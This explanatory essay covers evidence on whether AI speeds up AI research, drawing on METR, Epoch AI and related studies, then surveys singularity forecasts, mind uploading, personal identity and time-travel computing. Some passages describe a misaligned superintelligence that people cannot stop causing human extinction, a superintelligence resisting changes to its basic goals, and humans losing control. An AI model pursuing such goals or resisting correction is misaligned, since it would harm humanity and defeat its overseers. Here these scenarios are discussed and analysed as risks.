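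Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 to early 2026 as in the two years before. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so METR measures Anthropic's recent progress against a period when the industry was already moving fast.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests this more carefully, using four measures of AI ability: Epoch's index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and a score from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight types of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months of results. It then added later data and repeated the test.

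Three of the measures had clearly sped up. A pair of straight lines described them best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their trend was then two to three times as steep. One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a definite date, but it didn't fit best overall. Several types of accelerating curve did well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

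WeirdML V2 scores showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch suggests the benchmark's strict conditions may be the cause. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and AI companies have not focused on training for that. The exception is still a problem for claims about self-improvement, because the benchmark's tasks come from machine learning itself. But Epoch had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change.

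None of this shows that AI caused the earlier speed-up. It coincided with a new way of training models, which human researchers had developed.

The tests are also becoming less precise as models master them. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest problems in the set. If the horizon doubled every four months, that range would cover fifteen months of progress. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

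### How much faster the researchers must be

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have boosted human researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from better software and larger training runs. If both used to contribute equally, and training runs are growing no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. If software used to contribute twice as much as training runs, it only has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it, and uses a range of two to three.

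Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, research effort rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling effort takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even more labour is needed. Cotra estimates the requirement at roughly tenfold, meaning that each researcher thinks, reads and types ten times as fast, which is a much larger gain than ten times the staff would bring.

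Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about twelvefold, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. It may be partly luck, because the same steps applied to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up give anything from about twofold to 25-fold, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The self-reports also have all the weaknesses of the earlier surveys.

### Choosing the right experiments

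Faster programming helps less if researchers run the wrong experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI systems choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. They created eight AI research problems, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The system under test described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent programmed it, ran it on a single chip and reported the result. This agent was the same in every run, so a system couldn't score well just by being a good programmer.

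For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Every attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and an AI system reached it in 20, the system had a "compute multiplier" of 2.

The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run. The leading systems' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

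Judged by final scores alone, ignoring chip time, the leading systems showed no such acceleration. They improved at a constant rate throughout, doubling every 14.6 months. Both results can be true because scores tend to rise slowly late in a run. For example, an expert might reach 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A system that reaches 1.0 after 20 hours is only slightly ahead at that point, but its multiplier is 2 because the expert took twice as long to reach the same score.

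The multiplier matters more if chips limit the pace of research, since finding the same result in half the time allows twice as many rounds of experiments, while the final score matters more if progress depends on finding things that people would have missed. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model, which raised its estimate of the chance of an explosion driven by better research judgement alone from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the three-month doubling will continue and applies to research at AI companies.

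That second assumption is doubtful because the test uses problems with quick, clear feedback and doesn't require the systems to decide which problems are worth solving. The evidence on that kind of judgement is less favourable to AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs of proposals, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

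Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar pattern in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The field is different, and people may disagree about which questions are good, but both results suggest that AI has become much better at answering research questions than at choosing them.

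### Discoveries

Discoveries are a useful check on benchmarks because an unsolved problem has no published answer for a model to memorise. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate. The most striking cases came later. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

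These proofs show that AI can produce results of the highest importance in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about the rate of discovery, which Cunningham and Rush set out to measure. Companies choose famous problems and announce their successes, and outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed. The timing of publication can also distort the measured rate. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers in October, a monthly count of results would have jumped even if the models had produced them steadily over the previous six months.

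The rate of discovery could also rise and then fall back. A new tool may quickly solve the easier problems, leaving harder ones that take longer. And if a company uses ten times as much computing power on mathematics, it will probably find more proofs even without a better method. A record of discoveries per dollar would distinguish between these explanations better than a list of discovery dates.

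Mathematical discoveries are weak evidence about the feedback loop, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, wouldn't make the next AI model any easier to train. Discoveries about AI itself would be more relevant. In April, METR classified contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, by whether they came from people or AI agents. Such contests have a clear score and a public history, but their training runs are much smaller than those at leading companies.

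### Tasks that nobody can grade automatically

Eryk Salvaggio thinks benchmark gains show less about self-improvement than enthusiasts suppose. Companies train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and benchmarks mostly contain similar problems. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting gains in programming and mathematics are real, but argues that they won't necessarily extend to the other abilities self-improvement requires.

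Epoch AI gives a similar warning about the three measures that had accelerated, which mostly test programming and mathematics. METR also says the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks. Salvaggio's point therefore narrows the scope of METR's finding more than it contradicts it.

Salvaggio's best evidence comes from an experiment in the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies, and the human researchers graded the results. By Salvaggio's account, the agents managed the engineering but "failed spectacularly" at the rest. They ignored feedback and continued with approaches that had obviously failed.

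This is good evidence that AI could not yet do open-ended research alone. METR also concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". But the speed-up that METR measured happened in a company where people choose the questions and discard the failures, and agents that do very badly on their own can still save those people a great deal of time.

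Salvaggio's argument is more relevant to what would happen if people were no longer involved in the research. AI might quickly take over the parts of research that a program can score, but choosing which questions to study could remain a bottleneck.

### Faster, accelerating or self-sustaining

The data support the claim that AI speeds up AI research. METR's estimate is above 1 in every analysis it tried, and METR ruled out the most obvious alternative cause. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the strongest evidence for AI's share of it is still secret.

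The evidence that the speed-up is growing is mixed. AI's contribution has clearly increased, since Claude leads far more of Anthropic's research than it did in February and the best systems choose experiments more efficiently. Staff estimates of the speed-up have also risen, from a median of twofold among heavy users in the earlier survey to fourfold and then about twelvefold. If people always exaggerated by the same factor, the real speed-up would have grown sixfold, but the figures come from different groups and the latest is informal.

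More help from AI does not necessarily make progress keep accelerating. If the returns ratio r is about 1, as some estimates suggest, research effort has to grow as fast as software efficiency. If efficiency used to triple each year and now improves at twice that rate, it rises ninefold a year (3 × 3), and so must effort. More people and chips have been supplying roughly a threefold rise, so AI has to supply another threefold rise every year to maintain the new pace.

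METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over a year, so it doesn't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of that year. The company's earlier estimates don't show this either. Mowshowitz lists one of at least 1.5, from about six weeks before METR's report, and another of about 1.7. The first is a minimum, and the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding recent internal models to the data.

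*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop in AI research into three stages to see what can be learned about each. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Nobody has yet observed this loop sustaining growth on its own. Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout the period, so the data can't show how the loop would behave without those additions.

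Davidson raised his estimate of the first stage the most, because a moderate improvement in the models seems to have greatly increased the labour supply. He raised his estimate of the third stage only a little. Some recent progress came from techniques that made improvement easier, which suggests that effort produces more progress than he had thought.

On the second stage, he thinks the doubling rules out the strongest views about computing bottlenecks. If labour and computing have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double research effort on the same chips. That limit is too low to explain software improving two and a half times as fast, if AI labour is the cause. At METR's low figure of 1.3, software would need to improve only about one and a half times as fast, which even this strict limit would allow. Bottlenecks could also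 appear later, as the ratio of labour to chips rises.

Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress, and Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the details behind this judgement. The judgement matters because, according to Cotra, if each improvement speeds up the next, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

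Davidson regards the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, which he thinks "could go either way". Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times faster, and he believes society is not prepared for that.

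## What is claimed about humanity after the singularity

Writers on the singularity have predicted immortality, comfortable retirement, abundance and extinction for humanity, often from similar forecasts of machine intelligence. Their predictions differ because they make different assumptions about who will control the machines and whether a human mind can run on a computer.

### Merging with machines or giving way to them

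In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that people and machines would merge, leaving "no distinction" between them. He expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to link the brain to computers, and the artificial part of each person's mind to grow until it did nearly all the thinking.

Linking a brain to a computer requires a safe connection to a very large number of neurons. Vinge estimated in 1993 that a link to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but only if engineers placed the electrodes with great precision and knew the fine structure of the visual system. Adding a new channel while keeping the existing ones would be far harder. He suggested experimenting on animal embryos, whose brains could develop with the electrodes already in place. Even a perfect link might not keep people important for long, because once the machine does nearly all the thinking, the attached brain adds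 very little and a machine without one may do just as well.

Vinge had hoped that enhancing people would be clearly safer than building AI, but he gave up that hope after a reviewer of his paper pointed out that the first enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". He added that people evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, which would inherit our culture instead of our genes and eventually leave us behind. Vinge summarised a gentler version in 1998, in which "old-style humans get the earth, but hardball competition rules elsewhere". People survive in this version only if the machines leave the Earth alone. The comparison with children gives little reason to expect that, since human children care about their parents because of evolution and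 years of family life. Language models learn much of our culture from human writing, but learning what people value does not guarantee that they will share those values.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) works out the economics of "ems", computer emulations of particular people's brains. A company could scan one excellent lawyer and run as many copies as it had work for. Competition between copies would push wages down to the cost of running a copy, so ordinary people could no longer earn a living. But Hanson expects the economy to double every month or so, which would make people who own part of it very rich. If returns kept up with growth, $1,000 invested would become about $4 million in a year. People with no savings would depend on charity or the state.

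Hanson's scenario requires brain emulation to arrive before AI can do the same jobs more cheaply. In late 2026 this looks very unlikely, because AI already does a good deal of skilled work and nobody is close to emulating a human brain. His reasoning about wages would still largely apply to AI workers, because companies can copy them as easily as emulations. The scenario also requires people to keep their property rights in an economy that no longer needs their labour.

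### Abundance or extinction

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Robots would mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, and the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of electricity. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but he thinks people would find new things to do, and would still love their families and swim in lakes. Some would choose to "plug in" to computers, while many would live much as they do now.

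Altman thinks people will cope because exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". That is a fair description of a steady exponential, but he also suggests that AI may fit a decade of research into a year, or even a month. The growth rate would then rise enormously, and people's success in adapting to slower change is limited evidence that they could adapt to such a jump.

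Altman proposes two steps towards a good outcome. Developers would first solve the alignment problem, which means reliably getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term. They would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without concentrating it in any one person, company or country. His optimism depends almost entirely on these steps, but he doesn't explain how to carry them out. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to reassure readers when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

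If alignment failed in a system that people could not stop, the result might be human extinction, even if the system had no hatred of people. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

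Vinge thought one of the deadliest possibilities was a sudden intelligence explosion during an arms race. Two states, each convinced that the first superintelligence would bring final victory, would spy on each other and take greater risks as they got closer to building one. He hoped for a slow transition, which he considered much safer, but expected a very fast one. People could also lose control without dying out, and might live as many wild animals do now, safe only where a more powerful species has no use for the land.

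### How uploading would work

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Hanson's ems are uploads, and many hopes of living indefinitely also depend on uploading. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) notes that the more radical stages of human enhancement would require uploading or the gradual replacement of the nervous system with artificial parts.

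Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three methods:

- In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain and examine it layer by layer. They record the neurons and their connections, then load this information into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave.
- In gradual uploading, a tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place. The process continues until no original neurons are left.
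- In nondestructive uploading, a scanner records a living brain in enough detail to build the model, without harming it. Chalmers saw no such scanner on the horizon.

All three methods work only if computers can reproduce what each part of the brain contributes to thought. Chalmers assumes they can, but accepts that a digital copy would be impossible if some part of the brain behaved in a way no computer could calculate.

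The astrophysicist Adam Becker objects that brains and computers are too fundamentally different for Kurzweil's version of uploading to work. A brain stores much of what it has learned in the physical connections between its cells, so it has no file to copy, unlike a computer, whose programs are separate from its circuits.

This is a strong objection to the idea that uploading is a simple transfer of data, but a weaker objection to the idea of simulating a brain. Forecasters simulate storms on computers, although a storm is nothing like a computer. An upload would need a model of everything in the brain that matters to thought, and nobody knows how much detail that would take.

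The evidence so far suggests that a wiring diagram isn't enough. Biologists published one for a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they still could not reproduce all of its behaviour from the diagram. In 2024 researchers completed a diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Becker's objection leaves uploading possible but makes dates in the next few decades look doubtful unless AI greatly speeds up neuroscience.

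### Whether an upload would be conscious

A simulated brain might not have any experiences, just as a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious. Chalmers thinks that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. He concedes that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

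Chalmers's main argument uses gradual uploading, in which artificial neurons replace the originals one at a time. Suppose each does exactly what the original did, so the person behaves normally throughout. Consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade away or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component would have to switch off a rich mental life, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, at some stage the person would see only in black and white but sincerely insist that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds this hard to believe of someone whose mind is otherwise working normally, so he concludes that consciousness would remain.

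People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with damage to the visual parts of the brain are blind but insist that they can see. But these patients walk into furniture, whereas a partial upload would function perfectly, so Chalmers's argument is plausible. No experiment of this kind could confirm it, though, because an artificial brain that copied every function would say it was conscious whether it was or not.

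### Whether it would be the same person

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the one who was uploaded. Chalmers illustrates this by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kinds of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers, he would not survive just because the twin did.

The copying objection applies this thought to uploads. Suppose a scanner uploads Dave without harming him, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is the original, who keeps Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn the copy into Dave. Destructive uploading then looks like death followed by the creation of a replacement.

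One reply is that Dave continues as whichever survivor is most closely connected to him. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave no longer existed. Many philosophers dislike this reply because it makes one being's identity depend on the fate of another. Chalmers thinks a better reply comes from Derek Parfit's work on people who split in two. On this view, Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave in the sense that matters, even though he can't be identical to both.

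Chalmers also gives an argument that a person could survive uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It seems clear that he is still Dave after one month, and no later month seems relevantly different. After 100 months he is entirely electronic, and apparently still Dave. Anyone who denies this would have to say which month's replacement, and ultimately which single neuron's, killed him. If Dave can survive the process over 100 months, he could presumably survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. Instant destructive uploading is the limiting case, so perhaps he would survive that too.

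The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, although removing all of them does. Survival might come in degrees, so that Dave slowly dies over the 100 months. Chalmers replies that, if so, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might also be slowly killing us. Someone who is sure that instant uploading kills, and who sees no important difference between fast and slow replacement, can reverse the argument and conclude that gradual uploading kills too.

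Gradual replacement doesn't fully escape the copying objection either. If the surgeons kept Dave's old neurons and reassembled them after the 100 months, there would again be two candidates for being Dave, and one would have all the original parts. Gradual uploading does provide an unbroken stream of consciousness. Chalmers considers this an extremely strong reason to think the person survives, but people who think survival requires a living brain will disagree.

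Philosophers are divided on the related case of a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% towards the view that the traveller dies. Their answers varied with their theories of identity:

| What keeps someone the same person | Share holding this view | Traveller survives | Traveller dies |
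|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| A surviving brain or body | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Some further fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

David Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers included a question about uploading, which the 2009 survey did not. Of those who answered it, 27% leaned towards survival and 54% towards death. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload.

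This matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to escape death, but it would matter little to employers in Hanson's economy, since a copied lawyer does the same work whoever she is. Vinge raised a further problem in 1993. A mind that never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, but one that kept growing might eventually feel little connection with the person it had once been. Chalmers thinks someone could survive even a complete redesign of the mind if each step preserved enough psychological continuity, but this is the gradual argument again and has the same weakness.

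### How much anyone can predict

Vinge's claim that superhuman minds put an "opaque wall across the future" casts doubt on all of these predictions. The claim is too strong if taken literally, as the example of betting on Deep Blue shows, but even a milder version might rule out forecasts as detailed as Hanson's or Kurzweil's.

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to contribute to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and several criticised Vinge's claim that people can't foresee what follows the singularity. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can and already study many kinds of mind that differ from their own.

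In the mailing-list debate that followed, the programmer Hal Finney argued that even insects predict humans well enough for some purposes. A butterfly knows nothing about human motives, but it often escapes capture by flying away from large animals. Such predictions fail when humans use something the butterfly's evolution has not prepared it for, such as an insecticide.

Vinge responded with a weaker claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He still favoured the stronger version as an intuition but admitted he had no decisive argument for it. He had also come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, while far greater powers worked unconsciously beneath it. Such a mind would seem to us like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity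 - Clarifying Timing Claims*, saw little to object to in the weaker claim.

Unpredictability also makes a poor definition of the singularity. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, noted that if the singularity is the point beyond which prediction becomes meaningless, then whether it occurs depends on who is predicting. There would be no singularity for someone who could make one meaningful prediction, even if computing power grew as explosively as Vinge expected.

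Some limits apply to any mind, however intelligent. As far as physicists know, nothing can send a signal faster than light. Computer scientists have proved that, on any ordinary computer, the time needed to play perfect chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no superintelligence could find a method that is fast on every board. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1998 that people can discover such limits without knowing how future machines will work. In 1982, for example, physicists used decades-old quantum theory to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

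Another basis for prediction is that most large projects need energy and matter. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Doing so would help with a wide range of goals, though it wouldn't help a mind that wanted only to prove one theorem and then switch itself off.

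If many minds compete, those that use resources well will tend to grow while the others shrink, so economics should still apply to some extent. Hanson's forecast of falling em wages rests on this reasoning, which would fail if a single mind controlled everything or if the minds agreed to limit competition.

Bostrom put the most weight on a superintelligence's goals. He argued that a superintelligence with goals would normally avoid changing the most basic ones, because it would then be less likely to achieve them. People who knew those goals could therefore predict roughly how it would change the world. He expected it to have its creators' goals unless somebody made a serious mistake.

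That now looks optimistic, because developers shape a modern AI system's goals indirectly, through training, and can't reliably check what goals it has learned. Even if we knew the goal, we might not be able to predict much about the result. If a superintelligence's goal were to maximize pleasure in the universe, for example, we would still have to work out what such a universe would look like.

Anyone who calls the future literally unknowable can't also describe it with confidence. In *The Singularity is Near! What's Next?*, Olson (2011) writes that what happens after the singularity is "near-impossible to foresee", but three paragraphs later he finds it "fairly certain" that people will leave Earth and colonise space. Vinge mostly avoids this inconsistency by offering conflicting scenarios as possibilities, which he can do as long as he doesn't claim to know which will happen.

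But Vinge also wanted people to prepare, and to do that they need some idea of which scenarios are more likely. If they knew nothing, they would have no more reason to fear the singularity than to welcome it. The defensible version of his thesis is that people can predict some outlines but few details. The prediction that powerful machines will seek more energy is therefore much safer than Kurzweil's prediction that people will have merged with them by 2045.

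### The comparison with religion

The British philosopher John Gray has said that the singularity "echoes apocalyptic myths in which history is about to be interrupted". In 2005 the journalist Alex Beam called it "a Buck Rogers vision of the hypothetical Christian Rapture". Buck Rogers is a science-fiction hero, and the Rapture is the event in which some Christians believe Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven.

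The resemblance includes a kind of resurrection, as well as a coming transformation and an end to death. Chalmers considers whether a superintelligence could rebuild dead people from their writings, recordings, medical data and genes. He jokes that he writes about uploading partly to encourage our successors to reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

Some early enthusiasm sounded like faith, in that no disaster could count against it. In his contribution to the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity, and that its arrival was inevitable and good. He argued that if superintelligent beings exterminated us, they would have reasons that we would accept if we were as intelligent as they were.

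Vinge felt a strong emotional pull towards Yudkowsky's essay and took this as a reason to be careful. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies have claimed that something is both good and inevitable, and that this combination persuades people whether or not it is true. He added that it sometimes is true.

This is the right reply to Gray and Beam on whether the hypothesis is true. People told stories about fire from the sky destroying cities long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, and those stories were not evidence that such weapons were impossible. To refute the intelligence explosion, critics have to show that the feedback loop is too weak or that something will stop it. Kurzweil similarly answers with his data on computing, but the data give little support to the claim that people will merge with machines or live indefinitely.

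The comparison is more useful as a warning about believers' judgement. If hope of escaping death were driving the forecasts, people would tend to predict that the necessary technology would arrive within their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in predictions of human-level AI in 2012 and found little sign of it. Soon after co-founding his institute in 2000, Yudkowsky began to worry that high intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence, and he later became one of the best-known people warning that AI could cause human extinction. He gave up a comforting belief because he found a flaw in the argument for it, which is hard to explain as wishful thinking, though Gray could fairly answer that ideas of apocalypse have always included damnation as well as salvation.

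## Why time travel became linked to the singularity

People have linked time travel to the singularity partly because physicists also use the word "singularity" for something inside a black hole, and partly because novelists have put the two ideas in one story, although neither Good's argument nor Vinge's involves time travel. Two more serious arguments for the link are that a superintelligence would build a time machine if the laws of physics allowed it, and that a time machine would make an extraordinarily powerful computer. Both depend on unsettled physics.

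### A word borrowed from black holes

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In *Omni* the following January, he compared the singularity with the centre of a black hole, thinking partly of his own work as a science fiction writer. He complained that it made it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. Writers who set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

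The comparison is about prediction. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, explains it with the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that at a black hole's singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down". But losing the ability to predict events doesn't change their order, so whatever follows a technological singularity would still come after it.

Black holes were already linked to time travel. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Black Holes*, some physicists speculated that a spacecraft entering a rotating black hole might survive and emerge in another place or time, though the crew would have to avoid the singularity, which would crush them. A reader who knew the word "singularity" from such stories could easily suppose that Vinge's singularity was a gateway to another time, although it is a period of history rather than a place.

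### What a superintelligence could build

In 1988, Kip Thorne of Caltech and two colleagues described how an "advanced civilization" might make a time machine from a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel between two distant places. According to a column in the science-fiction magazine Analog, the civilization would create a large wormhole, stop it from collapsing, and convert it into a time machine. Hawking's *Chronology protection conjecture* (1992) began with the same imaginary civilization. Imagining such a civilization let physicists ask what the laws of nature permit without worrying about cost or engineering.

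People who expected a singularity thought that such engineers might exist within decades. In *Bill Gates v.s. the Singularity*, a 1998 message to the Extropians' mailing list, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross reasoned that if breaking the order of cause and effect is physically possible, "we're likely to see it employed by a strongly superhuman AI" (Stross, 1998). In *Time Machine as Existential Risk*, Turchin (2025) makes a similar argument and suggests that competing superintelligences might soon build a device that sends a few bits of information into the past.

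The Extropians had been reading about both subjects for years. In July 1992, their magazine printed Moravec's *Time Travel and Computing*, the essay Stross had in mind. In 1995, The Observer's *The Tommorow People* reported that the magazine covered time travel and "traversable wormholes" along with the physics of immortality.

### Computers that receive their own answers

In 1991, Moravec imagined an electronic component with a negative time delay, so that a signal comes out before it goes in. He applied it to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once. With 20 cities there are about 60 quadrillion possible round trips.

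Moravec's machine checks whether a route is shorter than some limit. If it is, the machine outputs the same route, and if not, it outputs the next one on the list. The negative delay then sends the output back in time to serve as the input. A route that is too long can't be the input, because the machine would output a different one, and the input and output have to match. So a short enough route appears as the input, and the machine has to check only that one.

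He noted that finding the best arrangement of logic gates, or the fastest program for a task, is a problem of the same kind. Solving such problems could make the problem-solving machines more powerful, as in Good's feedback loop, but with a far larger gain at each step.

A simpler idea is to let a computer run for as long as it needs and send the answer back to the start. Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, give two reasons why this doesn't work. Someone who received the answer could change the question, which would create a contradiction. And a computation that takes 10^1000 years is still impractical even if somebody reads the result early. They therefore allow only short computations inside the time loop.

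Their calculations use a model that the physicist David Deutsch published in 1991. In this model, what enters the loop and what leaves it must match only in their probabilities. Suppose a woman travels back and kills her grandfather before he has children. If the probability that she is born is p, the probability that he survives to have a family is 1 − p. The two must be equal, so p is 1/2 and there is no contradiction.

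Aaronson and Watrous proved that a computer with such a loop could quickly solve every problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that an ordinary computer could solve given unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. One example is deciding whether White can force a win within a set number of moves from a given Go position, on a board of any size.

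Suppose a computation has three stages and its true answer is yes. The computer in the loop stores the current stage and a provisional answer. At stages 1 and 2, it moves to the next stage and keeps the provisional answer. At stage 3, it replaces the provisional answer with the true one and returns to stage 1. Any provisional "no" therefore becomes a "yes" after stage 3 and stays that way. The only consistent state gives each stage a probability of one-third, always with the answer yes. The computer carries out only one stage, and the answer is correct whichever stage it is. The same method works for a computation with more stages than there are atoms in the universe.

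A quantum computer with a time loop would be no more powerful than an ordinary computer with one. If the loop's size were unlimited, both would become powerful enough to solve the halting problem, according to *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016). The problem is to decide whether any given program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer can do this for every program.

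In this method, the time loop carries a record of the program's run. The computer sends a finished record back unchanged. It either extends an unfinished record by one step or cuts it back to the first step, with equal probability. If the program finishes, the complete record is the only consistent one. If it runs for ever, the record has one step with probability 1/2, two steps with probability 1/4, and so on. An unfinished record therefore shows that the program will never stop, and such a record is two steps long on average.

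Moravec had thought that infinite problems would remain unsolvable even with time travel, because any particular machine has a finite size. He used Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a statement that might be true but impossible to prove. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994.

These results depend on Deutsch's model. In a rival model by Seth Lloyd and colleagues, a loop of limited size probably couldn't solve every problem in PSPACE. Events might also satisfy the consistency rule in some other way, for example if the computer never switches on. The method works only when a program can recognise a good answer or work one out step by step. It could find the shortest route, but it could find a better mind only if someone first specified exactly what makes one mind better than another.

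### Novels, a joke and a hoax

Vinge avoided his own problem with prediction in the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). Its characters travel into the future inside "bobbles", sealed spheres in which no time passes. They emerge to find that the rest of humanity has vanished, and they can't go back to see what happened. The SF Encyclopedia notes that the book implies a singularity took place while they were away. This plot let Vinge write about ordinary people millions of years from now without describing a superhuman mind.

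In his 1998 message, Stross joked that Bill Gates, then the head of Microsoft, was a selfless time traveler from beyond the singularity, sent to delay it by setting back computing by twenty or thirty years. He cited Microsoft's talking paper clip as evidence. In the joke, the superhuman minds had responded by sending their own agent, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

In Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* (2003), a singularity long before the story begins produces the Eschaton, a superintelligence. The Eschaton forbids anyone to tamper with the past, because a time traveller could prevent it from ever existing.

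John Titor was an internet hoax that used "singularity" in the physicist's sense. According to Sirius in *After the Technotopian Decade, Comes A Visitor. A Time Traveler*, the story began in November 2000, when someone posting as TimeTravel_0 told an online group that he was an American soldier from 2036. Almost three months later he took the name John Titor on a forum for listeners of Art Bell's late-night radio show. He said the government had sent him to 1975 to fetch an IBM 5100 computer, which it needed to fix an old software problem, and that he had stopped on the way home to see his family.

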